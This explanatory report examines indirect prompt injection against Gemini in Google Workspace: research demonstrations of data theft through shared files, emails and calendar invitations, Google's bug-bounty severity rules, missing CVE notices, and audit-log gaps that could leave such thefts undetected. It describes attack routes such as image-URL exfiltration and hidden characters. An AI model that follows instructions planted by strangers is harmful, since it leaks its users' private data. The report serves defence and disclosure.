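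Tracking the origin of data helps when the plan includes a risky action. Suppose the clerk asks the assistant to send the hotel's budget to the accountant, and the assistant looks up the accountant's address in a shared file that an outsider has edited. The outsider may have inserted a false address. The software has recorded that the address came from an outsider's text, so it can stop or ask the clerk before sending the budget.

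The main drawback is that the assistant becomes less flexible. If the clerk says "Do what Anna asks in her latest email", the planning model can't write the steps because it isn't allowed to read the email. The assistant could refuse or ask the clerk to approve each step. Letting the email change the plan would bring back the original weakness. Someone also has to write the rules about who may receive which data, and strict rules will interrupt legitimate work.

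An assistant without such a design can also become less useful when someone attacks it. In *INFUSE*, attacks succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 8.4% of the time, but the model's score for completing the user's task fell from 75.0% to 52.6% when payloads were present. A fair comparison would therefore measure how much work each kind of assistant completes both under attack and in normal use.

Google DeepMind researchers worked on CaMeL, but Gavish does not mention it in Google's April 2026 account of how the company protects Workspace. Like CaMeL, the tool-chaining rules described there can block an action without recognising the payload. But the account does not indicate that Gemini in Workspace settles its plan before it reads a stranger's file.

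## Why do Google and researchers disagree about severity and rewards?

Google and researchers disagree mostly about how much harm a researcher has to demonstrate. Nobody can make a language model ignore every payload, so a patient researcher can usually find one that works on Gemini, and Google has to decide which of these findings to pay for and fix. It has paid for at least one report within a week and closed others as intended behaviour, usually without disputing that the attack worked.

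### How Google sorts a report

Google's VRP is a group of programmes with separate rules. Google (2023) published its first criteria for reports about AI products in October 2023, and for the next two years it handled AI-related abuse through its Abuse VRP.

A March 2025 version of Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* distinguishes security vulnerabilities, which are loopholes that Google needs to fix, from abuse risks, which are features that people can misuse because they lack enough protection. For example, Google Maps lets people review businesses, and someone who posts enough fake reviews could change a business's rating. Google wouldn't remove reviews in response, but it would try to make them harder to fake on a large scale.

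Indirect prompt injection often resembles the Maps example. The hotel clerk wants Gemini to read the caterer's budget, so Google can't solve the problem by removing that ability. An "abuse risk" label therefore doesn't mean Google considers a report trivial.

These invented reports illustrate the possible outcomes:

| What a researcher reports | Likely category | What the researcher can expect |
|---|---|---|
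| Anyone can open the hotel's files by editing a web address | Security flaw | A repair and perhaps a reward |
| A payload makes Gemini send the clerk's mail to the caterer | Abuse risk | New protections and perhaps a reward |
| Gemini gets a total wrong, with no attacker involved | Model behaviour | A request to use the feedback button |
| A payload uses a technique Google already knows about | Out of scope | No reward |

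In that version, Google accepted prompt injections that were invisible to the victim and changed the victim's account or assets. It also accepted injections into tools whose responses people or software used to make decisions directly affecting victims. It excluded known issues, misleading answers that users produced in their own sessions, and harmful uses of AI that were already possible with other tools.

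Google's wording about decisions was ambiguous. Someone who reads a false warning from Gemini and changes their password has made a decision based on its response, but Google may have meant only decisions made by software. The exclusion for users' own sessions doesn't clearly resolve the ambiguity, because it seems to concern people who trick the model themselves, and in these attacks a stranger tricks it.

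Google based the reward on the attack's impact and probability. It paid up to $13,337 for a high-impact attack if it rated the probability high, but only up to $1,337 if it rated the probability low, so two researchers who stole the same emails could earn rewards that differed tenfold. Google lowered the probability rating if the attacker needed prior access to the victim's account or if the victim was likely to notice the attack. It could also pay less for attacks that needed unusual user interaction.

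### What changed in October 2025

On 6 October 2025, Google launched a separate AI VRP. Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025), in *How we’re securing the AI frontier*, explain that it took over AI issues from the Abuse VRP and combined the reward tables for abuse and security. A single panel now judges each report and pays the highest amount either table allows. Two Google employees quoted in TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* admitted that the scope of AI rewards "wasn't always clear".

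The maximum amounts below come from SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* and, for the two $5,000 categories, from Particle News' *google launches dedicated ai bug bounty with rewards up to 30000*. They date from the program's launch.

| What the attack does | Highest basic reward |
|---|---|
| Changes the victim's account or data ("rogue actions") | $20,000 in flagship products, $15,000 in standard ones |
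| Takes sensitive data out | $15,000 in flagship and standard products, $10,000 in others |
| Helps with phishing in certain ways | $5,000 |
| Persistently manipulates what a victim's assistant takes into account | $5,000 |

Flagship products include the Gemini app and the main Workspace apps. AI Studio and Jules are standard products. Bonuses for quality and novelty can raise a single reward to $30,000.

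News reports on the launch of Google's AI bug bounty conflict over whether prompt injection qualifies. SecurityWeek and Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* both list it as out of scope, but heise's *Google* includes invisible injections that change a victim's account among the qualifying bugs. The heise article also mentions an attacker using a calendar entry to open smart shutters and switch lights on or off, which closely resembles what Nassi and colleagues had demonstrated.

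They probably disagree because Google pays for certain kinds of harm that an injection causes, but not for an injection by itself. Google's own staff described the programme this way in a 2026 abstract for the DEF CON 34 security conference. *Google's AI Vulnerability Reward Program (AI VRP)*, by Kotheimer and Di Bartolo, lists data exfiltration and rogue actions caused by indirect prompt injection among the issues the programme covers.

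The new programme therefore seems to have changed the reward amounts and the clarity of the rules more than the underlying principle. According to Infosecurity Magazine, researchers also have to verify their findings and explain the threat in plain language. A payload that only makes Gemini recite a poem would therefore make a weak submission.

Reports about Gemini Enterprise may fall under a different reward programme. The March 2025 version of Google's *Cloud Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* covers Google Cloud products but directs Workspace reports to the general VRP. Noma's GeminiJack report involved both because it described a Cloud product that leaked Workspace data. The published accounts do not specify which programme handled the report or whether Google paid Noma.

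### Does one rule explain the verdicts?

Reports that show data leaving or an unauthorised action seem to do better than those that show only a misleading answer. Nine published cases allow a rough test of this.

| Report | What the researchers showed | Google's response | Fits the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rehberger, February 2024 | Gemini follows invisible tag characters | Accepted as a valid bug | No |
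| Martin and Yeung, 2024 | False answers and a phishing message | "Won't Fix (Intended Behavior)" | Yes |
| Nassi and colleagues, February 2025 | Meeting titles leaving, home devices switching on | Added defences | Yes |
| Tenable, search personalisation, April 2025 | Saved information leaving through a link | Classed as an abuse risk and paid | Yes |
| Noma, June 2025 | Company data leaving through an image | Confirmed and repaired | Yes |
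| Miggo, published January 2026 | Private meetings copied into a new event | Confirmed and repaired | Yes |
| FireTail, September 2025 | False details about a calendar event | Dismissed as social engineering | Yes |
| Antigravity, November 2025 | Data leaving through an image | Called intended behaviour | No |
| Tenable, Gemini Cloud Assist | A phishing link in a summary of system logs | Made links unclickable | No |

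The rule fits six of the nine cases, so it is useful but not reliable. Companies also tend to publish their most impressive findings, so the nine cases are not a random sample.

Martin and Yeung of HiddenLayer showed that an email could make Gemini tell its user to reset a password at a fake Google address, but they did not show Gemini sending data anywhere. When they later reported a payload in the speaker notes of a presentation, Google said it already knew about the issue and that the behaviour was intended. Either reply would have been enough to deny a reward, but together they are odd because Google was calling intended behaviour a known issue.

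Google reached a similar verdict on FireTail's finding because it considered the attack social engineering, in which an attacker deceives a person instead of breaking into software. For example, a false organiser name on an invitation does harm only if someone believes it.

Tenable's personalisation attack also relied on deception, because the victim had to click a link. But Gemini had already put the victim's saved information into that link, so clicking it would send the information to the attacker. Tenable reported the flaw on 4 April 2025. Google classed it as an abuse risk the next day and paid a bounty on 10 April, though Tenable does not give the amount. Under the new programme, Google might class the same report as a security issue. TechRadar reports that the programme's eight categories are numbered S1, S2 and A1 to A6. The letters apparently stand for security and abuse, and S2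 is probably data exfiltration.

The exceptions are harder to explain. Rehberger and FireTail used the same kind of hidden characters, and neither needed to steal data to show that Gemini could read them. Google accepted Rehberger's report in 2024 but rejected FireTail's 18 months later. Google may have considered the technique old by then, but that would be a reason to refuse a reward, not to call it social engineering. Google also treated a data leak in Antigravity as an accepted consequence of how the product worked. Antigravity is a code editor, so that decision may not indicate how Google would treat a leak from Workspace.

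Gemini Cloud Assist is an exception because Google changed the product when the only effect shown was a misleading answer. The change took little work, and the effort a repair requires may influence Google's decisions as much as the harm does.

Neither the payment nor the label is a good guide to when Google will fix something. Google paid Tenable after six days, but did not provide details of the fix until 112 days after the original report, and had asked Tenable to delay publication. However, nine months after HiddenLayer published Google's refusal, Google announced link redaction, a defence against the kind of phishing message it had called intended behaviour.

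### The case for paying only for demonstrated harm

Google can argue that HiddenLayer found a new way to deliver phishing. An attacker who can email someone can already write a false password warning in the message. If Gemini repeats the warning, the victim still has to believe it and visit the attacker's site. Companies have dealt with phishing for decades through spam filters, warnings and two-step login, and these still work when the message comes through Gemini.

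Google also has a practical reason not to pay for every rewording of the same payload. Even at $500 each, 1,000 rewordings would cost $500,000, and Google would learn nothing new from most of them. The AI VRP had paid out $350,000 by the end of 2025, after about three months, according to TechRadar's *Google paid over $17 million to bug hunters in 2025*.

The fear of too many reports is realistic. In *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*, Keverenge (2026) describes how Google stopped taking product vulnerability reports through its open-source reward programme after a sharp rise in automated submissions, many of which Google said were invalid. Google had warned in March about AI-generated reports of bugs that did not exist. The AI VRP is a different programme and did not close, but anyone can use the same tools to generate reports about Gemini.

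Even before that flood, only one in six reports about AI products led to key improvements, according to Google (2025). Google received over 150 reports in the first year of its AI rewards and paid over $55,000 for them, or roughly $370 per report. Invited researchers earned much more at an AI hacking event in Tokyo in April 2025, where they filed more than 70 reports and received over $400,000, according to Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review*. That is more than $5,000 per report, so Google pays well for some AI research.

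Kotsovinos and Flynn give another reason for keeping content problems out of the VRP. They want people to report these through each product's feedback feature, because it records details such as the model version and the user's context. Google's safety teams need those details to work out what went wrong and retrain the model. This makes sense for a rude or inaccurate answer but works less well for a planted one, because a victim who doesn't realise that a stranger influenced the answer has no reason to report it.

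The argument about duplicates is strong but supports a narrower policy than Google's. Google could pay once for each new technique or delivery route and nothing for reworded versions of known attacks. The Abuse VRP rules already let Google treat closely related reports as one.

### The case for taking misleading answers seriously

Researchers can reply that the same weakness often leads to both misleading answers and data theft, and that Google keeps changing the tools and displays that determine whether data can leave the system.

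The published attacks support this. In 2024, HiddenLayer used a shared file to change an answer, and Google called this intended behaviour. A year later, Noma used a shared document to take company data in an attack called GeminiJack. HiddenLayer had already found the part of that attack that is hardest to repair, although the products were different and Noma also needed an unfiltered image. Miggo's theft likewise used an ability that Nassi and colleagues had thought harmless to privacy.

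Google's policy may also encourage researchers to delay their reports. A researcher who finds a new way to inject instructions can earn little by reporting it immediately, and would earn more by spending several weeks looking for an exfiltration channel and then reporting a complete data-theft attack. Google would get a better report but learn of the first weakness later. There is no direct evidence that researchers have delayed reports for this reason.

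The other argument is that people are more likely to believe a phishing message when Gemini repeats it. The recipient of a phishing email can check the sender, and Gmail may put a warning on the email. Gemini's version appears in a Google panel next to accurate information about the user's own mail. Martin and Yeung's payload was in white text, so the user could not easily see where Gemini's message had come from. The argument seems likely to be right, but the researchers sent the email to themselves, so they couldn't measure how many more people would believe it.

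Google partly accepts this argument and recognises that its brand can make a deception more dangerous. SecurityWeek reports that the AI VRP rewards attacks that persistently inject HTML into Google-branded sites seen by other users, if there is no warning about user-generated content and the attack would make phishing convincing. A single false sentence in a summary does not meet those conditions, even though it may deceive the reader just as well.

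Google can reasonably refuse to pay for every prompt injection, but its labelling of HiddenLayer's reports as "intended behaviour" is harder to defend. No customer wants an assistant that obeys a stranger's email, so "known weakness, no reward" would have been more accurate. The label matters because customers and journalists may read it as Google's judgement of the risk.

### Who benefits from a high or low rating?

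Most of the companies behind these reports sell security products. HiddenLayer, Noma and FireTail sell protection for AI systems, and Miggo, SafeBreach and Tenable sell security software or testing more broadly. A frightening finding brings them press coverage and potential customers, so they have a reason to give attacks memorable names, call them zero-click and emphasise the worst possible outcome. This incentive also affects which remedies they recommend.

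Not all of the research comes from security vendors. Rehberger publishes his findings on his own blog, and Nassi and Cohen are academics, though they worked with a SafeBreach employee. Vendors also don't always choose the highest severity rating. Tenable rated the search-personalisation flaw it found as medium, although the flaw could expose a user's location and saved information.

Because the vendors have a commercial interest, their claims about how much an attacker could take, how many people were at risk and which product would have stopped the attack deserve more caution than their demonstrations. Google confirmed Noma's and Miggo's findings, and it paid Tenable. Even in the HiddenLayer case, where Google refused to act, it called the behaviour intended, which does not dispute the test result.

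Google also has an interest in the outcome, because it sells the products, decides how serious the reports are and pays the rewards. By calling a problem intended behaviour, it avoids a payment and an embarrassing entry in its security record. An outside body could judge disputed reports more neutrally, but researchers cannot appeal to one within the VRP, where Google alone decides on payment.

### Why customers may never get a notice

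A CVE identifier is a number assigned to a security flaw in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, a public list of known flaws. Companies use these numbers to check whether they run a vulnerable version of a program that needs an update. This works well for software on a company's own computers. But Gemini runs on Google's servers, so Google can change it for everyone at once, and customers have no update to install.

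Google's decision on a report also affects whether the flaw gets a CVE number. Software makers usually assign these numbers for their own products, and Google has little reason to assign one to behavior it considers intended. Even when Google accepts a report, assigning a number can be awkward. The entry for GeminiJack could describe the missing image filter, but Google can't name a version of Gemini that never follows instructions from strangers.

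A public record is still possible despite these obstacles. EchoLeak has an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, even though Copilot also runs on its maker's servers. Google has published a numbered notice about a storage flaw in Gemini Enterprise. But GeminiJack seems to have no CVE number, and Tenable's advisory on search personalisation has only Tenable's own reference number.

Administrators therefore have to rely on the researchers and the press. If the hotel had used Gemini Enterprise in the summer of 2025, its administrator could not have learned from Google's release notes that the product had this flaw, when the risk began and ended, or whether the hotel's settings had reduced it. News articles reported some of this, but not until December.

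The missing CVE numbers also distort comparisons between products. Many companies track risks with software that relies on these numbers, so a flaw without one would not appear. An administrator who compared Copilot and Gemini Enterprise by counting CVEs would find EchoLeak but probably not GeminiJack, and might conclude that Google's product never had such a problem.

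## Have real attackers used this, and would a victim notice?

There is no publicly confirmed case of an attacker stealing an organisation's data by getting Gemini to follow instructions in a shared file, email or invitation. Researchers have repeatedly shown that this is possible, but only in accounts they controlled. Malicious instructions for AI systems do appear on public web pages, and criminals have used prompt injection against real companies, though the known attacks targeted programmers' tools.

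### How a demonstration becomes an "incident"

Some secondary reports suggest that GeminiJack had victims. The OECD monitor's entry on the flaw has the overall label "AI incident", with an AI-generated explanation that the flaw "directly led to harm". The entry collects 11 articles, and the monitor's notes classify GeminiJack as an incident for nine of them. For the other two, from SC Media and Security Boulevard, the notes classify it as a hazard because neither article reported actual harm. According to one of the nine notes, harm has already occurred because attackers "could steal data". That phrase only describes what was possible, so "hazard" is the better label.

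The statements that nobody has used an attack each cover only one technique. Google's statement is about hidden text in emails, and TechRepublic's report is about SafeBreach's notification attack.

### What Google found on the web

In April 2026, Google published a survey of malicious instructions on public websites. The company's threat researchers searched Common Crawl, an archive of the English-speaking web that adds a snapshot of two to three billion pages each month. Software first picked out pages with familiar phrases such as "if you are an AI". Many of these early matches were harmless, because research papers and security articles quote such instructions. Gemini then judged the purpose of the suspicious text and whether it fitted the page, and people reviewed the results.

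Most of the real instructions were pranks, guidance for AI summaries, or attempts to promote a business or keep AI agents away. One site lured agents to a page that never finishes loading. Only a small number of payloads were designed to steal data, and Google's example was a website author's experiment. Google did not find significant use of the data-theft payloads that researchers published in 2025.

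Google reported a 32% increase in malicious instructions between November 2025 and February 2026. It didn't give the underlying numbers, so the rise could be from 100 pages to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* describes the sample correctly, but its headline is stronger than Google's conclusion that attackers were experimenting with limited sophistication. Google expected both the number and the quality of attacks to grow.

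The survey provides little evidence about attacks on Workspace. It looked for payloads left on websites for any AI system that visits, but an attacker who wants the hotel's mail sends the clerk a private file. Common Crawl skips pages behind a login, so it could not have found that file. The survey also started from well-known phrases, so it may have missed web payloads written in plain English, as Miggo's invitation was.

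Google has not published a similar survey of what strangers send to Gmail, Drive and Calendar, although it could run one because it already scans much of that material for spam and malicious instructions.

### What Mandiant saw criminals do

Mandiant, a Google-owned company that investigates break-ins, has stronger evidence of real attacks. Its *AI risk and resilience* (2026), published in September, draws on Mandiant's investigations and Google's threat intelligence from the past year. The report does not survey a defined sample, so it can establish that something happened but not how common it is.

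In March 2026, Mandiant responded to numerous incidents linked to UNC6780, a group also known as TeamPCP. The group stole private AI data and credentials for AI services. It also used more than half a dozen methods to exploit AI tools and open-source software, including prompt injection against AI coding assistants and security scanners built on language models. Mandiant's description does not show how much of the stolen data, if any, the group obtained through prompt injection.

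A case study in the same report comes closer to a complete theft. An attacker hijacked a session between a software company's programmer and an AI coding assistant, and the assistant recommended a package that the attacker had poisoned. A worm then spread to about 100 of the company's code repositories and stole passwords and source code. But this attacker was already on the programmer's computer and the poisoned item was software, two advantages the hotel's caterer would not have.

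Coding assistants are an attractive target because they often run commands and have access to passwords. An office assistant that mostly reads and summarises is less useful to an attacker, although Google keeps adding to what Gemini can do.

### Would the clerk notice?

A victim probably wouldn't notice the attack from Gemini's answer. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro. The attacks had to stay hidden from the user, and every model failed at least some of the time.

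The clerk might see a broken image or an unfamiliar calendar event. A notice that Gemini excluded some content would be a clearer warning, but it would appear only if Google's classifier had caught something. The hotel would have to rely on records to find a theft the classifier missed.

| Trace | Where the hotel could look | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| The caterer's file | The clerk's Drive | The caterer can change or withdraw it |
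| The clerk's use of Gemini | Gemini audit log | No field for the question, the answer or the files |
| Files Gemini read | Drive log | Probably omits the caterer's file |
| Messages Gemini read | Gmail log | Google added these events only in autumn 2025 |
| The conversation | Gemini's history, or Google's archive tool | The clerk may have deleted it |
| The image request | The hotel's own browser or network records | May show only the server's name |
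| A new calendar event | The clerk's calendar and the Calendar log | Looks like an event the clerk created |

### What the Gemini log leaves out

The Gemini audit log, where a victim would probably look first, contains little detail. According to Google's *Gemini in Workspace Apps Activity Events*, each entry gives the kind of action, the app, a broad category and the feature the user started from. Google's *Gemini for Workspace log events* adds the user's address, the time, the network and the device. The hotel could learn that the clerk asked Gemini a question from the Drive side panel one morning, but neither page lists a field for the question, Gemini's answer or the files it retrieved.

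Google seems to have designed the log mainly to track how people use Gemini. Google's *Access Gemini Audit logs using the Reporting API* (2025) suggests using it to measure adoption, find "power users" and see who needs training, and only then mentions security investigations.

The retrieved files appear in a different log. Since June 2024, Drive has recorded an "item content accessed" event for each file that Gemini reads to answer a question (Google, 2024). Google's *Updates to Gmail log events* (2025) describes a similar event for mail. An administrator who compared these logs might see that the clerk used Gemini in Drive and that, seconds later, Gemini read a batch of old messages about rival caterers. That would be a good reason to investigate, but an ordinary question can also make Gemini read a lot of mail.

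The victim's log may not show the file that carried the attack. Google's *Drive log events* explains that most events are recorded only for files owned by users with a supported edition of Workspace. When an outsider shares a file with an employee, or the employee opens it, only the outsider's organisation records the event. If the same rule applies when Gemini reads a file, the hotel's log would show Gemini reading the hotel's budgets but not the caterer's file. The caterer's log might show that instead. Google does not say whether the rule covers Gemini, but an administrator could check with two test accounts.

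Drive also records searches, including the search terms and information about the results. These records could reveal a second search triggered by a payload, such as one for "acquisition" after a question about catering. The documentation refers to searches that a user performs, so it is unclear whether Drive records Gemini's searches too.

### Keeping the file and the conversation

Companies use Google Vault to preserve and export Workspace data, often for lawsuits. Google's *Supported services & data types* says that a company's retention rules and holds do not cover files owned by outsiders. The hotel can export the caterer's file only while the clerk has access to it, so the hotel should copy the file before confronting the caterer. A payload in an email is easier to preserve because Vault can hold the message.

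What Vault can do with conversations depends on the product:

- **Gemini app:** Vault could already search and export conversations, and Google (2026) added retention rules and holds in June. If a user deletes a conversation that is on hold, administrators can still read it. Otherwise a user can normally delete it or start a temporary chat that Gemini never saves, since both options are on by default, according to Google's *Temporary chats and conversation deletion control for Gemini* (2026).
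- **Gemini in Workspace:** Side-panel conversations were not saved at all until a rollout that Google (2026) completed in April. By default, Gemini now keeps them indefinitely, but users can delete them. Releasebot's *Google Workspace Updates & Release Notes* reproduces Google's October announcement that Vault can export them. Retention rules and holds are still to come, according to Digital Matters' *Google Vault Gemini Exports Reach Gmail and Docs* (2026).
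- **Gemini Enterprise:** A company can send prompts, answers and audit records to BigQuery, Google's data warehouse, as Mitchell (2026), in *Google Cloud links Gemini Enterprise logs to BigQuery*, reported in July.

A saved answer could be the best evidence of a theft. If it includes the image's URL, it shows exactly what data was taken. But no saved conversation exists for a theft through the side panel in 2025.

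The hotel's own network records may also help. Web traffic is normally encrypted, so unless the hotel decrypts it, the records would show that the clerk's browser contacted the caterer's server but not the mail written into the web address. A browser might contact the same server for an innocent reason, such as loading the logo in a newsletter. A request from Gemini's browsing tool would probably not appear in these records.

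### Six months of logs

Workspace keeps the Gemini, Drive, Gmail and Calendar logs for six months, and administrators cannot extend this period, according to Google's *Data retention and lag times*. Google also warns there that in rare cases an event may never be reported. Administrators can export the Gemini log to BigQuery, as Google's *Export Gemini Audit logs to BigQuery* (2025) explains, and presumably keep the copy for longer, but this only helps if they set up the export before they need it.

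Workspace logs go back six months, and some flaws take longer than that to become public. Noma published GeminiJack on 8 December 2025, just over six months after finding it. A customer who checked the logs that day would have found records back to about 8 June. Records from before Noma found the flaw, when Google may not have known about it either, had already expired.

### What the lack of known victims proves

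Perhaps few people have tried, Google's defences have stopped them, or thefts have gone unnoticed or unreported. More than one of these explanations may be true.

The arithmetic for repeated attempts also shows how much depends on detection. If each of n thefts has an independent chance p of becoming publicly known, then:

chance that none is known = (1 − p)ⁿ

| Chance that a theft becomes public | Number of thefts at which complete silence has less than a 5% chance |
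|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Nobody knows the chance that any one theft would become public, but given the gaps in the logs and the lack of public notices, 1% seems more realistic than 50%. The absence of public reports is therefore decent evidence against thefts on a massive scale, but dozens of targeted thefts could easily have gone unreported.

For the period up to early 2026, the main explanation is probably that few attackers tried. Google's survey found little use of published data-theft payloads even on websites, where anyone can plant one for free. Attackers also had easier options. Mandiant wrote in the March 2026 edition of its report that the most pressing problems were rarely novel attacks specific to AI. This explanation is weaker for the months since, because UNC6780 has shown that criminals will use prompt injection when the target is valuable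 enough.

Google has the data to improve greatly on this guess. It could count the payloads that outsiders send to Workspace accounts, leaving out researchers' tests and rescanning older items with its newest classifiers. A low count would point to few attempts. If there were many payloads but Gemini rarely acted on them, that would mean the classifiers and training were stopping the attacks. The most revealing figure would be how often the Markdown sanitiser had blocked an image whose address contained a user's private data, because each such case would be an attack that had got past every defence but the last.

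Companies can test whether they would notice an attack. The hotel could share a harmless payload from an outside test account, ask Gemini a question that retrieves it, and see whether its security staff can work out from the logs what happened. If they can't, the hotel's lack of recorded incidents is very weak evidence that it hasn't been attacked. The hotel could also leave a fake password in a mailbox and watch for anyone trying to use it. An attempt would show that the mailbox had leaked, though not that Gemini was the cause.
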